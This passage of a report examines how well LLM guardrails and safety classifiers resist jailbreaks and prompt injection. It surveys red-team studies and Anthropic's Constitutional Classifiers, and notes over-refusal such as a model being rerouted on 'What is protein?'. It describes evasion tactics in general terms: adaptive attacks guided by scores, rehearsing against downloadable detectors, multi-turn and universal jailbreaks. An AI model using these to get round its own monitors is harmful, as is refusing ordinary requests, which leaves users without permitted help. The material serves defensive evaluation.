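Bassani and Sanchez's results include a real case. They put each of their 100 unsafe requests into 84 jailbreak templates that users had shared online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the resulting prompts on average, but every one of the 100 requests got past it in at least one template. A benchmark would report a detection rate of 90%, and an attacker willing to work through a public list would get everything through. (Granite Guardian 3.1 8B let through only one request in any template. It also flagged 45% of the safe requests in the same templates.)

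However, real attempts are not independent, and the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and warn that it may not hold when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty.

Similar attempts tend to fail together. A guardrail classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so sending a blocked prompt again achieves nothing, and sending a slight variation may achieve little. The typo results show the effect. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 11%, 6%, 13%, 9% and 8% of requests with the five kinds of typo. If those misses had been independent, an attacker who tried all five would have succeeded with

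$$1 - (0.89 \times 0.94 \times 0.87 \times 0.91 \times 0.92) \approx 39\%$$

of requests. The actual figure was 20%.

Some requests are also much easier to get through than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the success probability as varying from request to request, and separates repeated attempts at one request from attempts spread over many. Imagine that half of all requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance at all. The average is still 5%, but after 50 attempts at one randomly chosen request, the chance of success is about 50%, not 92%. In general, for a given average,

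$$E\left[1 - (1-p)^k\right] \le 1 - (1 - E[p])^k,$$

so variation between requests always pulls the result below the simple formula. This is some comfort to a company worried about one particular secret. It's less comfort if the attacker will settle for any harmful answer and can move on to an easier request.

Chance also affects the main model, which usually picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request once but answer it later. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old model, with no guardrail. None succeeded on a single try, but by their main evaluator's count, half succeeded within 100 tries. That share may be too high, because the evaluator had 100 chances per request to mistake a failure for a success. If an input filter misses a request, it will usually miss it every time, so the attacker can keep asking until the model answers. An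 output filter, however, can check each new answer.

Attackers who get better with practice cause the largest departure from independence between attempts. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 5% and rises with each attempt, a simple formula that assumes a constant 5% chance understates the risk.

### Attackers who learn from each answer

An adaptive attacker adjusts each attempt based on how the guardrail responded to the last one. How quickly this works depends on what the attacker can see.

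An attacker who sees only labels learns whether the guardrail blocked each attempt, and all blocked attempts look the same. On the travel company's chatbot, even the label is unclear, because a polite refusal may come from the guardrail or from the model.

An attacker learns far more from a score than from a verdict alone. If the threshold is 0.5 and two blocked texts score 0.99 and 0.80, the attacker knows that the second came closer to passing and is the one to build on. A service that returns a confidence value or severity level with its verdict gives attackers some of this information.

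An attacker who has a copy of the model can test as many texts as they like on their own computer, where the company won't see the failed attempts. They can also calculate how each change to a text would affect the score. Anyone can download an open guardrail such as Prompt Guard.

Two studies tested guardrails against attackers of this sort. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to get protected models to act on prompt injections. Their success rate was above 90% against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) got attacks past six detectors, including Prompt Guard and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, with success rates of up to 100%.

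In Wavestone's comparison, by contrast, the guardrails from Google, Microsoft and Amazon each blocked at least 95% of automated attacks. The two kinds of result are compatible, because a company may see figures like Wavestone's in its logs for months and then figures like the others when a determined person attacks.

### How far the attack results apply to live products

Nasr and colleagues fed the detectors' scores back to their automated attacker, but a live service can withhold those scores. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take. A 90% success rate under those conditions doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against an ordinary chatbot.

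A company can hide the guardrail's scores, limit how often customers can send requests, and suspend accounts that trigger too many alarms. If each attempt has a constant, independent 5% chance of success, an attacker whose account is suspended after ten failed attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding before the suspension, compared with 92% over 50 attempts. This helps, but how much depends on how hard it is to open another account. Strict limits also penalize innocent customers when the guardrail raises many false alarms.

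Hiding scores works best for a hosted product such as Model Armor. It helps much less with PIGuard and the detectors from Protect AI and Meta, because an attacker can download all three and practise in private. An attack that works in private might still fail against a company's own settings. The attacker would also have to find out or guess which detector the company uses, though that guess is easy if the company picked the most popular free one.

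An attacker who plants a prompt injection in a hotel's web page may get even less feedback, because the chatbot's reply goes to the customer. But if the chatbot is open to the public, the attacker can ask it about the hotel and read the reply.

The products have changed since 2025, and newer versions can be much better, at least on fixed tests. At a 1% false positive rate, Liu found that the first Prompt Guard caught 9.5% of the AgentDojo injections and 2.9% of those in τ-bench, while the larger version 2 model caught 69.4% and 57.9%. On BIPIA, though, detection fell from 36.0% to 10.4%. Liu used only published attacks that didn't adapt to the detectors, and therefore describes all the detection rates as upper bounds. The same limit applies to the strong results for Horizon-Labs.

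Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are easy to install and block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". This matters because many of the people who attack a travel chatbot will presumably paste in something they found online and give up when it fails. A fixed test set of public jailbreaks is a reasonable model of these attackers, but a bad one of somebody who wants a particular customer's records and has time to keep trying.

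The 2026 retests do not show whether current detectors would hold up better. Liu and Fomin tested several of the same products, but with fixed attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker, a language model that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds, but tested it on nine defence set-ups for keeping secrets, not on the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues had attacked.

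Across more than 20,000 attacks, every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings on, leaked all their secrets, the first two within ten rounds. The only defence that leaked nothing was an output filter in the application's own code, which faced 15,000 attacks. That result is encouraging for a company that needs to protect a password, because ordinary code can search every reply for a known string. It is much weaker evidence about filters for dangerous advice, which can take many forms.

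## How quickly do AI systems fail in red-team engagements?

When testers attack companies' AI systems, they usually find a serious failure within minutes or hours. The best-known figure comes from Zscaler, which attacked systems in about 25 corporate environments and announced in January 2026 that the median time to the first critical failure was 16 minutes. 90% of the systems failed within 90 minutes, and the fastest failed in one second.

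In a red-team engagement, testers attack a system to find its failures. The time to first failure runs from the start of the engagement to the first failure the testers rate as serious, so it depends on what they consider serious and how fast they send attacks. Zscaler explains neither. It also doesn't say whether the systems had guardrails, so a buyer can't use its 16-minute figure to estimate how long a guardrail would hold out.

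Other testers have measured hours of expert work, cost in dollars, or the share of attempts that succeed. Only one of the exercises described here attacked commercial guardrails on their own, and its published results are in attempts instead of minutes.

### What counted as a critical failure

Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) describes more than 222,000 attacks on "25+" corporate environments (25, according to the news site CIO Dive). About 199,000 of the attacks ran without a technical error. Every system had at least one critical failure, and in 72% of the companies (18, if there were 25) the first test found one.

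Zscaler doesn't define "critical". The most common failures it recorded were biased answers (49%) and off-topic answers (47%). Next came manipulation (45%) and a "competitor check" (45%), which presumably covers what a system will say about rival companies. Privacy violations (33%) and phishing (30%) were lower. A travel chatbot that recommends another airline or chats about football is embarrassing, but few security teams would call that a breach, and many guardrails aren't meant to stop it.

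Zscaler probably rated only some of the failures as critical. If 40% of attacks succeeded and every success counted as critical, a system would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through its first ten attacks, and the median time to a critical failure would be far below 16 minutes unless the testers worked very slowly. Nobody outside the company can tell whether an off-topic answer was ever rated critical.

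A "test" must also mean something longer than one prompt. If the first prompt had produced a critical failure in 72% of the companies, the typical system would have failed within seconds. A test is more likely a batch of attacks that takes several minutes to run. (The 72% counts companies and the median seems to count systems, so the two needn't match exactly.)

Zscaler also breaks down its results by type of failure, counting them in "pairs", a unit it doesn't explain. Its percentages imply 95 pairs, of which 67% had a security failure, 64% a safety failure, 60% a violation of the business's rules, and 42% a made-up or untrustworthy answer. If each pair includes one system, about a third of the systems had no security failure, and their critical failure was of another kind.

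The detailed breakdowns may be unreliable. A chart comparing eight attack strategies gives a sample size of 135,443 for each, which would total almost 1.1 million attacks, about five times as many as Zscaler ran.

### Whose systems were they?

Zscaler doesn't explain how it chose the environments. The data come from its own red-teaming work, so the companies were presumably customers. Some may have asked for a test because they suspected a problem, or had a system tested before adding its protections. Others may take security more seriously than most. The sample could therefore look worse or better than corporate AI in general.

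The report mentions "brittle guardrails", but it doesn't name any guardrail product or compare results for systems with and without one. The phrase could just as well refer to the models' trained refusals.

Zscaler gains from alarming results. The consulting firm EY, which works with Zscaler, lists a red-teaming service and a monitoring product called AI Guard among Zscaler's tools. This commercial interest shows more in the report's wording than in its numbers. The case study refers to a "first critical failure", but the key findings say that "most" systems "can be breached in just 16 minutes". The 16 minutes is a median, so half the systems took at least that long, and a failure such as a biased answer isn't a breach.

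### What 25 failures out of 25 can show

A result of 100% sounds final, but 25 is a small sample. Suppose a share $q$ of all corporate AI systems would fail such an exercise. The chance that 25 randomly chosen systems all fail is $q^{25}$, and setting this to 5% gives the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$q = 0.05^{1/25} \approx 0.89$$

The true failure rate could therefore be as low as about 89% (a one-sided 95% bound). The figure for the first test is much less certain, since 18 failures out of 25 gives a 95% range of roughly 52% to 86%. Both calculations assume a random sample, which this almost certainly wasn't.

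The sheer number of attacks also makes a perfect score nearly impossible. Zscaler ran about 8,000 completed attacks per company. If each had a 0.1% chance of causing a critical failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.999^{8{,}000} \approx 99.97\%.$$

Mistakes in judging whether attacks succeeded could produce the same result. Zscaler doesn't describe how it judged this, but with so many attacks it presumably used software for most of them. If that software wrongly recorded a critical failure once in every 1,000 attacks, each company would have about eight false critical failures.

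So the finding that every system failed is believable but not very informative. The number of critical failures in each system, and what the testers gained from them, would be more useful.

### The same 16 minutes in July

*Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* (Underhill, 2026) reports on a 90-day exercise in which AI was the attacker. Zscaler used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to probe dozens of companies for weaknesses and found mostly ordinary ones. In 90% of the companies, remote-access equipment was exposed to the internet, and 53% had internet-facing systems with flaws that criminals were already known to exploit.

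The article nevertheless puts the median time to first critical failure at 16 minutes and says 90% of environments failed in under 90 minutes. Two exercises this different are unlikely to produce the same two numbers. Zscaler or the article probably carried them over from January. The article's subheading also presents the median as a minimum ("as little as 16 minutes"), although the fastest failure in January took one second.

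The July exercise therefore doesn't add clear new evidence on how fast AI systems fail. If a buyer sees the 16-minute figure in several articles, the articles are probably all describing the same exercise.

### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sets a much harder goal. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak, one method that defeats a system's safeguards across most of a set of forbidden requests. They have found one in every system they have tested.

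The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards using an attack that was already public, while the second system took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

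The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That figure compares only two systems, which the institute doesn't name. The 7 hours also include inventing an attack, whereas the 10-minute test used one that somebody else had already invented. An attacker given the newer method would presumably need only minutes too, until the developer fixed the weakness.

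Jailbreak times vary as much within one system as between systems from different developers. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one system took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent systems from different developers took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

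The 10-minute figure is probably the relevant one for the travel company, because developers have concentrated their strongest protections on weapons, while the company worries about fraud and other customers' bookings.

The UK AI Security Institute attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, including safety training, quicker repair of known jailbreaks, and real-time monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These monitors are guardrails, so the 7 hours are some evidence that a guardrail can slow an expert down. But the experts attacked all the layers together, and the developers built the monitors for their own models, so a company can't assume that buying one would add 7 hours to the time it takes to jailbreak its own chatbot.

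More capable models are not reliably more robust. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). It concludes that robustness depends mainly on how much effort the developer puts into defences.

More recent tests have also taken hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

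According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Six hours for cyber requests is longer than the 10 minutes Davies gives for requests outside biology, although the systems and requests were different.

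### The price of a universal jailbreak

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand automated prompts to four leading models and estimated, in dollars, what an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks.

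An attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58 to find, and one for cyber requests alone cost $24. Finding an attack on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

GPT-5.6 appeared very strong in one test but was broken within hours in another. This may be partly because OpenAI fixed the reported weaknesses before FAR.AI tested the released model. The attackers also differed. FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort attacker who runs the software and doesn't learn from the results. When FAR.AI added expertise, the number of universal jailbreaks rose about tenfold for some models. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200. The $14,000 is the cost of one kind of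 search, and a skilled person might find a jailbreak for less.

### Attacks on models without extra filters

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's AI security researchers Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers without separate guardrail products. They compared how the models handled single-prompt attacks and attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns of a conversation. An attack counted as successful if Cisco's evaluation system judged that the attacker had reached the objective.

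| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 stopped 97% of the single prompts, but about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. It would have seemed almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 if judged only on single prompts.

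Multi-turn attacks did not work better than single prompts against every model. Against all three of Amazon's Nova models, their success rates were 26 to 35 percentage points lower. The single-turn and multi-turn tests of closed models used different sets of attacks, so some of the difference in results may come from what the attackers asked for. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

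The differences at the bottom of the table are too small to support a firm ranking. Each model faced around 470 multi-turn attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within a conversation aren't independent. If each conversation counted as one observation, the margin of error for Nova 2 Lite would be about five percentage points, at least as large as its lead over Claude Opus 4.5.

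The 11.2% attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 is also per attack, not per conversation. With nearly five attacks per conversation, anywhere from 11% to about 54% of conversations could have contained a successful attack, depending on how the successes were spread.

Conley and Chang chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the content filters that a finished product might have. The results therefore show how many attacks a guardrail may have to stop, but not how well any guardrail stops them. Cisco, which bought the guardrail start-up Robust Intelligence in 2024, has an interest in showing that models need extra protection. The most useful result for a company may be that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks without any added product.

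### Attacks on cloud guardrails

In *When Guardrails Bend*, Enkrypt AI reports making 2,160 attack attempts against Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Prompt Shield, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, and Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. According to its press release (Enkrypt AI, 2025), none of them blocked every attack, and the Microsoft and Meta systems let more than half through. The release gives no figure for Amazon.

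None of the guardrails blocked every attempt, but even a very good one would be unlikely to. If the attempts were split evenly between the three suppliers, each faced 720, and a guardrail that stopped 99% of attacks would have less than a 0.1% chance of blocking them all. The finding that more than half of the attempts got past two suppliers' guardrails is far more serious.

Enkrypt AI's result is also hard to reconcile with Wavestone's comparison, in which Microsoft's guardrail blocked at least 95% of automated attacks. The difference could come from the attacks, the settings, or how each tester counted a block. Enkrypt AI criticises "default protections" and offers advice on better configuration, which suggests that it tested standard settings. The press release doesn't separate Meta's two products, so Enkrypt AI may also have counted requests for harmful content against Prompt Guard, which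 isn't meant to catch them.

Enkrypt AI's account of its tests also omits false positive rates and how often the main model would have refused the requests that got through. Enkrypt AI competes with the products it tested. Anaconda, the software company that now sells Enkrypt AI, complains on its page *Enkrypt AI* that customers need one vendor for red-teaming and another for guardrails. The tests are also more than a year old, and the suppliers may have changed their products since.

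### Why minutes, attempts and expert hours don't share a scale

The results of 10 minutes, 16 minutes and 7 hours measure different things, so they can't be ranked directly. Converting one into another requires information that the testers rarely publish.

Take the 16 minutes first. Suppose testers send $r$ attacks per minute and each has an independent chance $p$ of causing a critical failure. The median time to the first failure is then

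$$t_{\text{median}} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{r \ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.69}{r\,p}.$$

If a system's median time to failure is 16 minutes at one attack a minute, each attack has about a 4% chance of success. For a system with the same median at 100 attacks a minute, the chance is about 0.04%. A report that gives only the time would make the two systems look equally robust. A tester could also shorten the time by using a faster computer.

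Counting attempts avoids this problem, but attempts aren't all comparable. An attempt can be a prepared prompt that software sends in a fraction of a second, or one step in a conversation that builds on earlier steps. Fifty copies of a known attack sent by a novice aren't equivalent to fifty attempts by someone who studies each answer.

The hours an expert spends breaking a system are a closer measure of the effort a serious attacker would need. But this measure excludes work done by computers, and it depends on who the expert is and which attacks the expert already knows. The UK institute's team has practised for two years, which helps explain how it could break one system in 10 minutes.

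The tests also have different goals. Zscaler measured the time to the first critical failure of any kind, while the institute measures how long its experts need to find a method that works across a whole set of dangerous requests. The travel company's chatbot could fail a scan in 16 minutes by revealing a customer's address, yet resist an expert's attempts to get instructions for a biological weapon for 7 hours. Both results would be correct, but the 16-minute one would matter more to the company's customers.

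| Test | What the testers attacked | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler | Whole applications; guardrails not stated | Minutes to first critical failure | Median 16 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models with their developers' safeguards | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes and over 7 hours |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Models with their developers' safeguards | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak | $58 to over $14,000 |
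| Conley and Chang | Models without a product's filters | Share of multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 7.9% to 88.3% |
| Enkrypt AI | Guardrail products | Share of attempts that got through | Over 50% for Microsoft and Meta |

Comparisons within a row are much more reliable than comparisons between rows. If the same team, with the same goal, needs 10 minutes to break one system and 7 hours to break another, the second is probably harder to break, though the exact ratio means little.

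### How little of this concerns guardrail products

None of these five exercises produced a published time to first failure for a commercial guardrail. Zscaler timed applications that may or may not have had a guardrail, and the institute timed model developers' own safeguards. The test of commercial guardrails reported only success rates. The studies of adaptive attackers by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues and by Hackett, Birch and colleagues also reported success rates rather than times.

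A red team could fairly easily measure how a guardrail affects time to failure by attacking the same application with the guardrail off and then on. Each version would get equally skilled testers who hadn't seen the other version, and the team would define failure in advance. It would record every attempt and the elapsed time, including for testers who gave up. Leaving them out would make the guardrail look weaker than it is, because the recorded times would come only from successful attacks.

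The travel company could run a small red-team test on its own chatbot. If testers needed a median of 20 attempts to reach another customer's booking without the guardrail and 200 with it, the company would know roughly how much work the guardrail adds for an attacker. It could then compare those 200 attempts with the number it allows before suspending an account.

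## Can guardrails be made more robust, and at what cost?

Developers can make a guardrail much harder to bypass by limiting it to a narrow task and having people attack it for thousands of hours. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with the company's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version that outside testers attacked refused 44% of ordinary traffic. About a year later, Anthropic reported a version that refused 0.05% and added about 1% to computing costs.

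Testers still found ways to bypass the guardrails. Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic. A general-purpose guardrail product also has a harder task than a weapons filter.

### How written rules become a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic turns a "constitution" into training data. The constitution is a list of plain-language rules describing permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals.

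A language model not trained to refuse writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds harmless queries from contractors so that the classifiers also learn what everyday text looks like.

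The classifiers learn from labelled examples, as traditional moderation classifiers do, but nobody has to label the examples by hand. If Anthropic changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on this data. The input classifier labels the request. It also learns to block requests that ask for the answer in code, because the output classifier might not understand a coded answer. The output classifier gives a new score after every token the main model writes, and the system stops the answer at the first token $k$ for which

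$$s(x_1, \dots, x_k) \ge t.$$

The user can therefore start reading at once, without waiting for a filter to check the finished answer.

### Results from 2025

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards.

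None of the 113 reports that testers submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a bug in the software around the classifier kept sending text to the user for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it.

The prototype blocked 44% of ordinary messages, which makes this result much less impressive, because a filter that strict ought to stop many attacks.

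Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with smaller models, more examples of harmless text and rules covering only chemical weapons. They tested it with jailbreak prompts generated in advance, and counted an attack as successful if automated graders found that the answer addressed the harmful question in enough detail. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to less than 5%, but increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

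Those prompts were a fixed test set, but in February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week and try to make it answer eight questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares the paper's title, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

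The participants had some help that real attackers lack. Automatic grading showed them whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, a determined person got past the system within a week, although it had stopped over 95% of prepared attacks.

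### Cheaper and stricter in 2026

Some attacks had worked because the old system judged requests and answers separately, and neither looked harmful without the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement, an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It needed 50% more computing power. To reduce that, the researchers added a small classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one.

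In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. A probe is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. If $a$ is the list of numbers inside the model at a given token, the probe's score is

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The main model computes $a$ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

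The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two verdicts in a weighted average.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
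| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The attack took 30 hours to develop. They found no method that worked on all eight questions. The paper doesn't give the number of testers.

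The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on a single vulnerability. If the final version were no better than the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also changed over time, with new questions and larger rewards.

When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073%, and the final version refused 0.05%, about a third less. The two designs in between refused even less. Anthropic's summary of the work reports a larger drop, 87%, because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025.

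However, the 0.05% counts every request the system flagged during a month-long trial. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate could be lower. At 0.05%, a service with 100,000 requests a day would refuse 50 of them.

Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version that uses a small classifier and a larger one. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers.

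### Filters on the newest Claude models

Even when average refusal rates are low, guardrails can be very frustrating for people who work near a forbidden subject. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic made the filters so strict because Fable 5 has unusually strong hacking abilities without its safeguards.

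Switching to a weaker model when a filter flags a request makes false alarms less disruptive, since the customer still gets an answer. But the filter also flags real attacks, so this works only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer those too.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates it no more capable overall than Fable 5. The model's hacking filter uses the same two stages as the 2026 weapons filter, in which a probe checks all traffic and a classifier checks suspicious conversations. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the filter lets users look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because people who search compiled programs are more often attackers. Security professionals can apply to have some blocks lifted.

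This exception took a lot of work for a single subject. Anthropic had to decide which kinds of flaw-hunting to allow, train a filter to distinguish those from the rest, and check the identity of people who need more access.

### Why a weapons filter has an easier job

Each added subject brings new harmless requests that look suspicious. The rules on chemical weapons alone added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. With rules on all four kinds of weapon, the same method gave a false positive rate of about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues don't compare these figures, and they measured them in slightly different ways, but it makes sense that the rate would rise with more subjects. A general moderation product may have to cover a dozen subjects, including some, such as sex and violence, that often come up in harmless conversation.

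A weapons filter can also miss some requests and still be useful. Building a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs correct, detailed instructions for nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all $N$ steps is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. This calculation doesn't hold if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which works on every step. That is why Anthropic pays testers to look for one.

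The travel company gets no such benefit from partial success, because its chatbot does harm if it gives a stranger even one customer's address. The hostile request may also look normal, since a fraudster asking about somebody else's booking uses the same words as a customer asking about their own. Injected instructions have no characteristic subject.

Anthropic also has resources that most buyers lack. It can read Claude's internal activity, whereas a company that rents a closed model can't attach a probe to it. It paid about $95,000 to the prototype's testers and $55,000 to the public trial's winners, not counting researchers' salaries. A supplier could spread such costs over many customers.

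### How much a second filter adds

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they miss the same attacks. For pairs in between, let $m$ be the miss rate of each filter and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The share of attacks that gets past both is then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1 - m).$$

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that pass both filters, out of 1,000 |
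|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between two filters' misses lets through nearly three times as many attacks as zero correlation would. A supplier who multiplies the two miss rates and advertises the result is assuming zero correlation.

Sharma and colleagues tested layered guardrails on a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme. With only Claude's trained refusals, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the input classifier. That is a useful gain, but to judge how independent the two classifiers are, a buyer would also need to know what share of attacks the output classifier stops alone.

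The 2026 paper has better evidence on independence. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, at a lower cost. The researchers had trained all of them on data from the same source, so the difference probably arises because the probe reads the model's internal activity and the classifiers read text.

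Cunningham and colleagues averaged each pair's scores rather than blocking whatever either one flagged. They set each pair's threshold to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, so the pairs didn't gain by flagging more. The travel company could use this method with two products that both return scores, but not if one returns only a verdict.

A company that can't use a probe can benefit from combining filters that check different things. For example, an output filter that searches replies for other customers' booking numbers will probably make different mistakes from an injection detector that scans incoming web pages.

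An adaptive attacker weakens any such calculation, because the attacker looks for the inputs that both filters miss.

Some layers only monitor conversations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude rate the safety of many conversations right after it replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 this method finds 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the 2026 weapons filter refused, but it's tolerable here because the system only flags conversations for investigation (Business Today, *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*).

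The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any harm that both miss. An attacker who fools Claude into answering may also fool it into giving the conversation a good rating. But a late flag can still help the company find the attacker's account and repair the filter before other people use the same method.

### A proof that no set of guardrails is perfect

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that perfect guardrails are mathematically impossible because, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026.

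The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation. He treats a guardrail as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it comes with a proof the program can verify. He also assumes there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.

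Now choose a large number $n$ and consider this statement about an unacceptable prompt $x$:

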